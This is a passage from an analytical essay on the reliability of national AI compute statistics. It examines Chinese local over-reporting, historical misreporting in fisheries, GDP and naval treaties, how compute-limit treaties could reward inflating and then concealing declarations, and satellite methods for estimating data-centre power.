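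Innocent mistakes do much less damage than deliberate overstatement, because they partly cancel out. Suppose 30 cities hold 10 EFLOPS each. If each city's report is typically wrong by 20 per cent in a random direction, the total of 300 EFLOPS will typically be off by about 11, or less than 4 per cent. If every city overstates by 20 per cent, the total will be 60 EFLOPS too high. *The Marine Fisheries of China* (Watson, Pang and Pauly, 2001) quotes the economist Robert Dernberger's point about Chinese official statistics that local units all have the same reasons to misreport, so their errors tend to run in the same direction.

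Small exaggerations can also build up as figures pass up through levels of government. If a company, its city and its province each add 10 per cent, the ministry receives a figure 33 per cent too high.

### China's race to build computing centres

In February 2022 China launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme to process data from the crowded east in western regions with plentiful renewable power. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that the central government encouraged local governments to build somewhat ahead of demand, and that more than 30 cities were developing AI computing centres by November 2025.

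Local officials hoped to attract investment and improve their political standing, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, and they offered developers subsidies, tax breaks and cheaper rents. Beijing hadn't chosen Shaanxi as a hub, but the province built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, advertises 125 EFLOPS and wants to become the "world compute valley", 廉 (2026) reported. The city sets aside 128 million yuan a year (roughly $18 million) to support the industry.

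Beijing wanted the whole country to reach 300 EFLOPS by 2025, measured at FP32. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) lists the 2025 targets of seven places, which add up to 487 EFLOPS. Some of the seven may have been counting at FP16, which at least doubles the rated speed of most AI chips. Either local ambitions ran far ahead of the national plan, or the places used different units and the sum is meaningless. The city of Zhongwei, in Ningxia, aims for 800 EFLOPS at FP16 by 2027, although the whole of Ningxia had only 31 at the end of 2024. Hanso thought this target looked unfeasible but found that Ningxia's government documents support it.

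Much of the new capacity has stood idle. A Beijing industry association cited by Hanso found that customers were using only 34 to 41 per cent of the racks (the frames that hold servers) in three western clusters. The Strategist puts usage at some western data centres as low as 20 to 30 per cent, against an official goal of more than 60. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the state research institute CAICT, singles out centres led by local governments and state-owned platforms as needing to deliver more.

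Idle chips and a shortage of chips can exist together. Fang Lei, who chairs the computing company DataCanvas, said in an interview with 王 and 杨 (2026), in *从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺*, that most customers struggle to use more than 20 per cent of their GPUs in any one line of business, while high-performance compute remains scarce. (DataCanvas charges customers for the compute they use instead of the hours they rent, so Fang has an interest in pointing this out.)

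According to The Strategist, Xi Jinping eventually rebuked the provinces at a high-level party meeting, asking whether all of them really had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. He also warned officials not to make hasty investments and then leave their posts when the debts and failures appeared. An official who expects to move on in a few years can take credit for a large project and leave a successor to find customers for it.

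China's total could still be accurate, because a count of installed capacity should include idle chips. But idle capacity suggests that some officials cared more about the size of a project than its use, which would also give them a reason to exaggerate the size. Exaggeration is also safer when chips sit idle. If a centre claims 10,000 chips and has 7,000, customers will notice only if they try to use more than 7,000 at once.

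### How Beijing collects the figures

China has a national platform for monitoring computing centres and sending them work. CGTN (2026) reported that by the end of March 2026 it had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS, nearly three quarters of the 1.88 million total. The remaining capacity, about 510 EFLOPS or a little over 500,000 H100e, was outside the platform, so Beijing must have relied on some other source for that capacity.

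Connecting a data centre to the national platform doesn't in itself verify the centre's figures. CGTN describes monitoring and dispatch but mentions no audit. The technical manual for Xiamen's city platform, 厦门市算力调度服务平台 (2025), sets out a software interface for reporting indicators daily. If the national platform works similarly, it can pass on false figures without detecting them. Dispatching work provides some check, because a centre that accepts a job without the chips to run it will fail to finish on time. But this check is weakest for idle centres, which receive few jobs and can therefore exaggerate most easily.

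Chinese law forbids giving false data in official surveys. The rules for surveys of the digital economy (国家统计局, *数字经济统计监测制度*, 2026) allow fines of up to 100,000 yuan for companies and other institutions that do so, or up to 500,000 yuan in serious cases. Even the larger fine is less than 0.5% of what Hohhot sets aside for its computing industry each year. If the same penalties apply to reports of compute, a company could easily gain more from a subsidy than it would lose in fines, though officials who take part also risk their careers.

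In May 2026 the National Bureau of Statistics sent inspection teams to Xinjiang for about 13 days, and they invited people to report statistical violations, according to the bureau's newspaper, 中国信息报 (2026). The central government evidently still thinks local falsification is worth looking for. But two weeks is a short time to examine every kind of statistic in a region that size, and counting AI chips takes specialist knowledge.

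### Fish and meat

Nobody has published an audit of China's compute total, but researchers have tested other Chinese statistics that officials compiled in much the same way. In the most famous case, Reg Watson and Daniel Pauly, fisheries scientists at the University of British Columbia, asked in 2001 whether the sea off China could supply the fish catch that China reported.

Researchers divided the world's oceans into about 176,000 cells and built a statistical model that predicted the catch in each cell from conditions such as depth, temperature and ice cover, according to Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch*. The predictions were close to the reported catches in most places but far below them off China. For 1999, the model predicted a Chinese catch of 5.5 million tonnes, while China had reported 10.1 million, according to The Irish Times' *Something fishy about the figures*.

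The background study by Watson, Pang and Pauly suggests that local officials might have exaggerated because superiors judged them largely by production figures, so reporting a falling catch could harm their careers. China's fisheries chief denied this, saying fishing was too small a part of the economy to give anyone an incentive to exaggerate. But Associated Press (2001) reported that a spokesman for the same ministry had said a month earlier that, until two years before, officials had earned promotions for increases in the catch. The central office had few ways to catch exaggeration. Someone who handled the figures told Newsweek International (2002) that staff often rang local agencies to ask whether the numbers were real, and that the agencies said yes but gave no proof.

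These reports also distorted the world total. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles global catches mainly from national figures, and its total looked fairly constant. Watson and Pauly corrected for China and left out the Peruvian anchoveta, a fish whose numbers swing widely from year to year. They concluded that the world's catch had probably been falling since 1988.

The FAO replied in *Fishery Statistics* that it already knew of the problem and was working on it with China. It accepted the study as further evidence of a likely bias, but objected that the method needed many assumptions and that leaving out the anchoveta was arbitrary. It considered the size of the Chinese error still unknown.

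Szuwalski, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Marine seafood production via intense exploitation and cultivation in China*, go further and doubt that Watson and Pauly's study found over-reporting at all. Its model left out how hard each country fished, because Watson and Pauly assumed that catches everywhere were close to the most the sea could sustain. China has the world's most powerful fishing fleet, so its catch might be unusually high because its boats fish unusually hard. Heavy fishing also removes large predators, which lets smaller fish multiply and can raise the total weight of the catch. This is a serious objection to the figure of 5.5 million tonnes, but it doesn't account for the ministry's own statement about promotions, and Szuwalski and colleagues accept that there may be problems with the official data.

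China's meat production figures are better evidence, because the government could check them against its first national agricultural census in 1997. It then cut them by about 25 per cent, according to the FAO, so the old figures had been about a third too high. Not all of the overstatement was deliberate. The head of the statistics bureau blamed officials who wanted good performance reviews, but he also said that rural offices were short of staff and had estimated some of the numbers.

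In 1998 the government tried to remove the motive by declaring a policy of zero growth in the marine catch. Reported catches levelled off in nine of ten coastal provinces around that time, as we would expect if officials had been inventing the growth and were no longer rewarded for it. But Szuwalski and colleagues suggest that the policy may have been a response to real declines in how much each boat could catch, so the levelling off could also be genuine.

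### Economic growth and night-time lights

Similar incentives seem to affect reported GDP growth. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, Martinez (2022) used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 to measure how much growth governments reported for a given increase in night-time light recorded by satellites. Places usually get brighter as they get richer, and a government can't easily fake the light.

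The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. For example, if 10 per cent more light went with 3 per cent more reported GDP in a democracy, it would go with about 4 per cent more in an autocracy. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. In an example from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, true growth of 2 per cent becomes 2.7 per cent in the official figures. Over 21 years, that gap would make the economy look about 15 per cent larger than it is.

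The timing of the exaggeration, and the parts of GDP in which it appears, are consistent with deliberate manipulation. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates* (Martinez, 2017), found that the exaggeration was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became too rich to qualify for certain foreign aid, when it no longer had that reason to look poor. In *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (Harris School of Public Policy, 2022), Martinez adds that the exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government spending. Foreign trade figures are much less exaggerated, because the other country keeps records too.

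The 35 per cent depends on the assumption that, without manipulation, light and true GDP would be related in the same way under both kinds of government. Martinez tested many other explanations, such as differences in economic structure and electrification, but can't rule them all out. The satellite data are also poor. Gibson, an economist at the University of Waikato, points out that the older images are blurred and uncalibrated and can't register differences among the brightest places. In a test on almost 300 European regions, newer images predicted GDP far better.

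Chan, at Queensland University of Technology, found signs that democracies over-report growth too, and that an overstatement of about 1 per cent tends to precede a 0.5 per cent rise in support for the government. If democracies do over-report, Martinez's estimate measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies, and the full exaggeration by autocracies could be larger.

The average may also be a poor guide to China. Clark, Dawson and colleagues (2017), in *Chinese Economic Growth Doesn't Appear Overstated*, used night-time lights to estimate Chinese growth since 2012. Their estimates were never much below the official rate, and in many years they were above it. We therefore can't assume that taking 35 per cent off a Chinese statistic, for GDP or for compute, would make it accurate.

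The finding about trade probably applies better to compute. Overstatement should be smallest for imported chips, because foreign sellers have records of the sales, and largest for domestic chips in publicly funded centres, where the same local government may pay for the hardware, report it and take the credit.

### Announced and built data centres

Private companies also have reasons to announce more compute than they have. Building a large data centre requires money, a power supply, chips and a customer, and each is easier to get when the others seem to be in place. Lenders want to see a customer, the customer wants assurance of power, and the power company wants evidence that the developer can pay. An ambitious announcement can persuade all of them to commit, and so may come true. If one of them holds back, the announced capacity does not get built.

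The American company Fermi, for example, had a very successful stock market launch in the autumn of 2025 and aimed to have about 1.1 gigawatts running by the end of 2026. By April 2026 it had no main tenant and had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it no longer expected to meet the target, according to Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026). At the ratios of chips to power in Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, a site of that size would hold roughly 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e, and a national total that included planned sites would have counted all of them.

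Many other projects may be late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* reported that about 40 per cent of American AI data centre projects due in 2026 might miss their dates, and PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* reported that work hadn't begun on 60 per cent of those due in 2027. Both articles summarise the same Financial Times report, which relied on SynMax, a company that sells analysis of satellite images.

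SynMax checks satellite images for stages of construction, such as cleared land and foundations, then uses benchmarks from the research group IIR Energy to estimate when a site is likely to be ready. The Financial Times focused on delays of more than three months. Four companies told the newspaper that their projects were on track, and they may know of progress that satellite images don't show. SynMax also gains customers when investors worry about delays. Still, an image of an empty field is strong evidence that little has been built. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* adds that listed firms have announced over 50 gigawatts of new American capacity by 2030, much of which is planned but not under construction.

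A worldwide study by the data company Sightline Climate reached a similar conclusion. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported its findings that up to half of the data centres due in 2026 could be late, and that up to 11 gigawatts of that year's capacity showed no sign of construction in February. Eleven gigawatts is more than half the total power capacity of the 96 data centres that Epoch AI covers. Such projects typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so any that hadn't started by February were unlikely to open that year.

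Honest developers can miss their dates because they can't control permits, local opposition or equipment shortages, and most of these sites may open eventually. But the errors in announcements nearly all overstate how much will be built or how soon, because few developers announce a data centre and then build a larger one sooner. Announced capacity is therefore a poor substitute for installed capacity, even when every developer is sincere.

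### Why the most impressive figure wins

Officials who want prestige have little reason to report how much work their chips do. Suppose a city announces a 20 EFLOPS centre and installs 8 EFLOPS. Customers use 40 per cent of the installed capacity, or 3.2 EFLOPS, and software typically reaches about a third of a chip's peak speed, as in DeepSeek's training run. The centre therefore does about 1.1 EFLOPS of useful work, but the city can truthfully publish the 20 EFLOPS figure if it describes it as planned capacity.

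Peak speed is also easy to calculate by multiplying the number of chips by the manufacturer's rating. The result doesn't fall when customers leave or the network is slow, and it is easy to rank. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) presented the national total as the world's second largest, much as Chinese centres once boasted of their places on the Top500. A government that reported average use instead would have to explain why so much of the hardware was idle.

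Investors limit this kind of inflation when they have money at stake and can check the claims. Fermi had to disclose its missed target to a regulator, and its share price has fallen sharply. A city government has no shareholders who can sell, and the official who announced a data centre may have left the post by the time its emptiness becomes embarrassing.

Beijing has therefore started to change what it rewards. Zhongwei now pays developers only after they have installed equipment and found clients, which gives them less reason to put up empty buildings. The central government has also told cities not to build new large data centres where existing ones run below 50 per cent of capacity, according to The Strategist. This makes it riskier to claim chips that don't exist, because they have no customers and so lower the reported rate of use. But a city that wants to keep building now has a reason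 to exaggerate how busy its data centres are.

A rule against foreign chips may even lead some operators to under-declare. Tao reports that data centres with government support must use only domestic chips, and that unfinished projects must replace foreign ones. An operator that has already paid for Nvidia hardware could leave it out of its report or describe it as something else. The city's figures might then be too low for foreign chips and too high for domestic ones. If the two errors offset each other, the total Beijing receives could still be roughly accurate.

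## How a treaty limit first rewards inflation and then concealment

A treaty that limited AI compute would give a state a reason to over-declare at first and under-declare later. If governments negotiate a limit based on what each already holds, a state's declared starting level, or baseline, determines how much it may keep, so it gains by declaring more. Once the limit is in force, a state that wants to exceed it gains by declaring less. This change can happen within a few years, even if the state's rivals, investors and suppliers stay the same.

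### Two states and three kinds of limit

Suppose a smaller state holds 2 million H100e, a larger one holds 10 million, and they are considering three agreements. A freeze would let each keep what it declares at signature and add nothing. An equal cut would let each keep 75 per cent of what it declares. An equal ceiling would allow each 6 million, the average of their present holdings.

The table shows what each state gains from a 20 per cent misreport, in millions of H100e. Before signing the treaty, the state declares 20 per cent more than it holds. Afterwards, it declares 20 per cent less, so that a stock above the limit appears to be within it.

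| Agreement | State | Honest allowance | Gain from over-declaring before signature | Gain from under-declaring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Smaller | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Freeze | Larger | 10.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 25 per cent cut | Smaller | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| 25 per cent cut | Larger | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.875 |
| Equal ceiling | Smaller | 6.0 | 0 | 0 at first |
| Equal ceiling | Larger | 6.0 | 0 | 1.5 |

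Under the freeze, for example, the smaller state could declare 2.4 million H100e at signature and then legally acquire the 400,000 it lacked. If it instead declared its true total at signature, it could later build up to 2.5 million and declare only 80 per cent of that, which equals its allowance of 2 million.

A state that first inflates its declaration and then conceals compute gains more than the sum of what each would gain it separately. Under the 25 per cent cut, a smaller state that has 2 million but declares 2.4 million gets an allowance of 1.8 million. It can then hold 2.25 million while declaring 1.8 million. The agreement was meant to reduce the state's compute by a quarter, but the state ends up with 12.5 per cent more than it started with.

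The bias can reverse even if the declared figure stays the same. Under the freeze, the smaller state could declare 2.4 million chips every year. That figure would be too high at first, accurate once the state had bought enough chips to match it, and 20 per cent too low when its real stock reached 3 million. A rival that correctly marked the figure down in the first year would make its estimate worse by still doing so in the third.

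Neither state has a reason to inflate its declaration if the equal ceiling is already fixed, but negotiators would probably look at the declared totals when they chose it. If they averaged the declarations, the larger state could raise the ceiling from 6 to 7 million by overstating its total by 20 per cent. The smaller state has no immediate use for a higher ceiling and might prefer a lower one that constrained its rival, so it could have a reason to under-declare even during the talks. After signing, it would have no reason to conceal any compute until its total reached 6 million, which would take about three years at 46 per cent annual growth, the rate projected for China.

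If both states inflate by 20 per cent before a freeze, neither gains on the other, because the ratio stays at five to one, but their combined allowance rises from 12 to 14.4 million. Still, neither would want to be the only one to declare honestly. Inflation may also be safer than concealment, because inspectors usually arrive only after the treaty is in force, and by then a state may have bought the chips it falsely declared.

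### What counted as a finished battleship

The naval conference that met in Washington from November 1921 to February 1922 based its limits roughly on the fleets the powers already had. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, proposed that they stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap many of those they had, and fix the size of their fleets with regard to "existing naval strength". He wanted a ratio of 10:10:6 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

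The difficulty was how to count unfinished ships. Hughes gave credit for work already done, so a half-finished ship counted as half its size, according to a November 1921 newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand. In the State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan*, Hughes argued that this method put Japan nearer to 5 than to 6, so the offer of 6 was generous. The Japanese delegation counted differently and arrived at 147 for Britain, 100 for the United States and 70.5 for Japan, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

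Both counts could have been accurate. In an invented example, the United States has 500,000 tons of finished ships and Japan has 350,000, or 70 per cent of the American total. Counting unfinished ships adds 300,000 tons to the American total and 50,000 to the Japanese, which lowers Japan's share to 50 per cent. The United States did have many ships under construction. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his official report as New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922) recorded that the United States gave up 15 unfinished capital ships on which it had already spent $332 million.

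The sharpest dispute was over the Japanese battleship Mutsu. Hughes described her as launched but unfinished, and his plan would have scrapped her. Japanese newspapers replied that she was already in commission and so belonged with the ships the plan spared. Their claim was plausible, because in February 1921 the British government had told Parliament that it expected her to be complete by the middle of that year (Hansard, 1921). But the naval history site Navy General Board counts her among the ships under construction when the conference opened.

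How close the ship was to completion made little difference to the ratio, because the American method counted a nearly finished ship at nearly all her tonnage, but it decided whether Japan could keep her. A sharp cut-off like this gives a government a strong reason to claim that a ship is just on the right side of it. An AI agreement that counted only working chips would create the same argument over chips that had reached a data centre but weren't yet running.

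Japan made keeping the Mutsu a condition of any agreement, and the talks deadlocked on 30 November. In the settlement, Japan kept the 33,800-ton ship. The United States could finish two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones, and both would scrap older ships in return. The dispute over one ship added five modern battleships to Hughes's plan, but Japan did not improve its ratio. Salmond gives the final limits as 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 for Japan, exactly 10 to 6.

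Britain came closest to inflating its baseline. A few weeks before the conference, it ordered four huge capital ships, the G3s. According to Navy General Board, historians agree that the government ordered them purely to have something to bargain with, and that the Treasury never intended to pay for them. The negotiators counted the ships in the tonnage Britain was giving up, even though they existed mostly on paper.

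This may be too cynical about the Admiralty. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, tried to keep two of the G3s in the final settlement, which suggests that some British officials wanted them. The orders made Britain's sacrifice look larger, but they didn't raise its allowance, since Hughes had offered parity with the United States from the start. A state facing an equal cut in compute could make its own sacrifice look larger by declaring chips that were only on order and then cancelling the order as its contribution.

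### False tonnages in the 1930s

Once naval limits were in force, governments had reason to make ships look smaller. The Washington treaty limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each, and later agreements added more limits. Under a 1935 agreement with Britain, Germany could build a surface fleet about a third the size of Britain's. In 1937 the two countries promised to give each other full details of their building programmes at least four months in advance.

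| Ship | Declared tons | Actual tons | Actual above declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharnhorst (Germany) | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
| Bismarck (Germany) | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |
| Mogami class (Japan), each | 8,500 | about 11,000 | about 30% |

The German figures come from a navy document of February 1938 that prosecutors read out at the Nuremberg trials (transcript in PHDN, 1945). The document calls the Bismarck "F", but Weapons and Warfare also gives her nearly 41,700 tons. A third entry in the transcript lists 46,850 tons declared and 56,200 actual, again a 20 per cent excess. Accidental excess weight, though common in shipbuilding, wouldn't produce almost the same percentage three times. The document also lists the declared and actual figures side by side, so the navy knew the declared ones were false.

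In December 1936 Britain's First Lord of the Admiralty, Sir Samuel Hoare, passed one of these figures on to Parliament, saying he had "official information" that Germany was building two battleships of 26,000 tons (Hansard 1936).

Germany had a reason to declare 35,000 tons for the Bismarck, since its true size broke the limit. Understating the Scharnhorst's tonnage is harder to explain, because at 31,300 tons the ship was well within the limit. A lower figure used less of Germany's tonnage allowance and made the ship less alarming. According to the Battleship Bismarck Website, Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, testified after the war that Hitler had wanted a naval agreement to show Britain that he accepted its supremacy at sea. Raeder was on trial and had reason to stress peaceful intentions, but honest tonnages would have made that message harder to believe.

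Japan's Mogami-class cruisers show how a state can stretch a limit on a national total. The Washington treaty had not limited the number of cruisers, but the London treaty of 1930 limited Japan's total cruiser tonnage. Japan declared the four Mogamis at 8,500 tons each, which used 34,000 tons of that total. At their actual 11,000 tons they would have used 44,000, and each would have broken the separate limit of 10,000 tons for a single cruiser. The designers had aimed for about 9,500 tons, so roughly 1,000 tons of the difference per ship was deceit and the rest was unplanned growth.

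Japan is the only country that appears in both the inflation and the concealment examples, and its 1921 claim about the Mutsu may well have been true. Germany took no part in the Washington negotiations. The naval treaties therefore provide evidence for each behavior separately, but not for one government inflating its baseline with a false figure and then hiding the excess.

### Carbon credits for industrial gas

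A state or company can also raise its baseline by producing more of whatever the rule counts. Some Russian factories seem to have done this under a carbon market set up by the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. They earned credits for destroying two waste gases, HFC-23 and SF6, which warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Destroying the gas cost less than the credits were worth, so a factory could profit by making extra gas and destroying it.

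*Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) describes a *Nature Climate Change* study of four such factories. All four generated more waste gas after they began to claim credits. At one, the SF6 generation rate rose from a historical 2 per cent to 16.9 per cent. If its output was otherwise constant, about seven eighths of the gas it destroyed wouldn't have existed at the old rate.

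The rules had included safeguards against this, but three of the factories dropped them and the fourth never had any. Russia approved its own projects without international oversight. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that the three factories dropped the safeguards in 2011, the same year they increased their gas production.

Anja Kollmuss, who worked on the study, said in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* that the researchers couldn't prove fraud and could only point to the timing. Michael Yulkin, a Russian carbon market expert, rejected the finding. But the timing is strong evidence, and it fits a parallel scheme for developing countries, where *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it.

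The parallel scheme also offers a closer match to a treaty baseline. It set each factory's allowance partly from its production between 2001 and 2004, and some factories greatly increased production in those years, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. The article reports that others got too few credits, so the two errors may have cancelled out across the whole scheme. That would protect the climate, but the factories that had expanded would still have gained at the expense of the rest. (Some of them may just have been meeting higher demand.)

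Inspectors can catch a state that declares chips it doesn't have, but they can't object if it bought chips to raise its baseline, because its declaration is true.

### What an AI agreement might limit

Researchers have proposed limits on training runs, on data centres and on chips. These would push declarations in different directions.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers an agreement that forbids training any model with more than a set number of operations. This threshold doesn't depend on how much compute each state declares, so a state gains nothing by inflating its total during the talks. Once the limit applies, a state that wants to break it needs chips that nobody is monitoring. If the threshold is 10^26 operations and the state leaves 50,000 H100s undeclared, those chips could reach it in about 70 days at a third of their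 peak speed, roughly what DeepSeek reported for its chips. A state with 10 million H100-equivalents could therefore declare over 99 per cent of them and still have enough undeclared chips to break the limit.

Wasil and colleagues also consider limiting the size of each data centre. Like the 35,000-ton limit on battleships, this limit gives a state a reason to understate its largest sites but not its national total. The state could also declare one campus of 300,000 chips as three neighbouring data centres of 100,000 each. That declaration would be false only if the agreement defined a data centre carefully.

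Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track the chips themselves. States would report where their chips were, inspectors would count them, and cameras or devices on the chips would then keep them under observation. Scher and Thiergart consider exempting data centres with few AI chips, but warn that groups of about 5,000 chips in different places might be able to train a large model together. An exemption would give a state an incentive to declare many sites just below the cut-off.

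If the initial count decides only which chips inspectors will watch, a state that plans to cheat has an incentive to leave some out from the beginning. If the count also sets the state's future allowance, the state wants a high total and fewer chips under observation. It could try to get both by declaring chips it doesn't have and hiding some that it does. Its total might then be right, and inspectors would discover the false declaration only by looking for particular chips.

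Of these limits, only one on national chip holdings could lead states first to inflate their declarations and later to understate them, and only if negotiators based it on existing stocks, as in a freeze or a percentage cut. Limits on training runs and on the size of data centres mostly encourage concealment from the start.

### The American chip caps of 2025

The nearest real example of dividing AI compute among countries was an American export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, left 18 close partners of the United States largely free to buy advanced chips and kept strict controls on China. It set caps on purchases by most other countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, for 2025 to 2027.

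The cap was 790 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) puts the cap at roughly 50,000 H100s. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either FP16 or FP8, because halving the bits doubles the speed. Choosing between the two therefore couldn't change the count, whereas it can change a count in EFLOPS. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and security policies with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

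This was an equal ceiling, so a country couldn't get a larger allowance by claiming it already had more chips. The United States also did the counting itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security promised in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) to track licensed exports from 1 January 2025. American officials would approve most sales up to the cap and refuse most sales beyond it, according to the National Law Review.

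A country that had reached its cap would have had more to gain by misreporting what happened to its chips after delivery. Chips that broke, got lost or were resold elsewhere no longer counted towards the cap. If owners in a capped country had reported 20 per cent of its 50,000 chips as broken while still using them, the country could have bought another 10,000. Buyers could also have misreported who they were. A separate exception let each buyer import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence if it certified its own total. A single buyer secretly operating as ten companies could have imported about 17,000.

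The framework set some limits for large cloud companies as shares of their own compute. An approved company from a partner country could place no more than 7 per cent of its total in any one capped country. A company with 1 million H100e worldwide could install 70,000 there, but if it declared 1.2 million, it could install 84,000. A treaty baseline rewards inflation only until negotiators set it, whereas a share of a running total would have rewarded inflation every year. The company would also have gained by under-declaring its compute in the capped country.

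Nobody knows how much of this would have happened, because the Trump administration rescinded the framework on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply. The administration argued that the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged relations with other countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025).

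### Building ahead of a limit

If governments expect a limit based on existing stocks, they have a reason to build now. People worried about this soon after the Washington conference, which had not limited the number of cruisers. An article in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes warned that Japan would soon have 33 light cruisers to America's 22, and that a later conference might again treat "existing strength" as the standard. The article didn't show that Japan was building for that reason, and its warning was also a convenient argument for building more American cruisers.

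A more recent case shows how quickly buyers can react to a rumoured restriction. Goujon and colleagues report that the press described possible American controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, six months before the government imposed them in December 2024. Huawei used the time to stockpile the memory. But it was preparing to lose its supply, and would have had the same reason to stockpile if no one had ever counted its stock.

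A similar effect of treaty talk on AI compute would be hard to detect today. Companies and governments are already building as fast as money, chips and electricity allow, so a small extra motive wouldn't stand out. The motive is probably small, since the American and Chinese agreements of autumn 2026 don't mention compute, and a government has little reason to pay for more data centres to raise a baseline that nobody has proposed. It has even less reason to inflate a figure now, because negotiators would presumably ask for a new count.

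The incentive would become much stronger once negotiators named a date for that count. Governments might then keep obsolete chips plugged in, hurry deliveries to sites without power, or adopt a broader definition of national compute. They would also argue about the date. At 46 per cent growth a year, a state's stock rises by 20 per cent in just under six months, so half a year's delay would raise its baseline by as much as the lie in the worked example, without any risk of being caught. The delay would help the faster-growing state most, and if both states grew at the same rate, their ratio would not change. Negotiators could remove much of this advantage by choosing a date that had already passed, if they could still establish what each state held then.

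## What outsiders can check

An inspector with access can expose an inflated declaration far more easily than a concealed stock. Suppose a state declares 1,000 sites and a tenth of them hold no chips. An inspector who visits 30 at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one without chips. If the state instead leaves a single site off its list, and that site could be in any of 30,000 buildings, an inspector who visits 30 of them has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it.

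Without access, most of that advantage disappears. If a government announces 3 million H100e without giving addresses, finding an empty building doesn't disprove the figure, because the government never said where the chips were. Outsiders would have to show that the chips aren't anywhere in the country. American analysts faced the same problem with Soviet missiles and took years to resolve it.

Outsiders can still estimate upper and lower bounds for a state's total compute. The sites they find give a minimum, and records of chip production and sales give a rough maximum. A declaration below the minimum or above the maximum is probably wrong, but outsiders can say little about the accuracy of a figure in between.

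### Checking declared sites and searching for others

Baker and colleagues divide verifying an AI agreement into two tasks. The first is to check that a state's declared compute is doing what the state claims. The second is to check that there is no undeclared use of compute, either through unreported work at a known data centre or through chips that nobody reported. Those chips might be in a known data centre or elsewhere.

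Baker and colleagues discuss rules about how developers use compute, but the same division works for a declared total. Inspectors expose over-declaration by checking declared sites and under-declaration by searching for undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues argue that a scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part, since a cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would expose a false claim at a declared site 95 per cent of the time but find an undeclared site only 20 per cent of the time, a cheat who can choose either faces a 20 per cent risk of being caught.

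A state that wants to look strong gains nothing from a hidden data centre, so it has to inflate its declared compute and face the 95 per cent risk of detection. The weakest part of the scheme, finding hidden data centres, therefore matters only if a state has a reason to under-declare.

Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies could help with both tasks. They treat satellite images and public documents as less robust supplements, but researchers outside government have to rely mostly on these.

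### From cooling fans to chips

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually sits outside the building or on the roof. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team looks at cooling because they often have little other information about a site's power.

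Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the steps. Analysts recognise an AI data centre by its cooling units, its rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. They count the cooling units and their fans, then use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Finally, they make an allowance for heat that doesn't come from the computing equipment:

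power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ allowance for other heat

One building at Google's Omaha site, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit document.

Other estimates are less precise. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data, so it may do worse on new sites. Epoch AI believes that about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Analysts can also misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that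 size.

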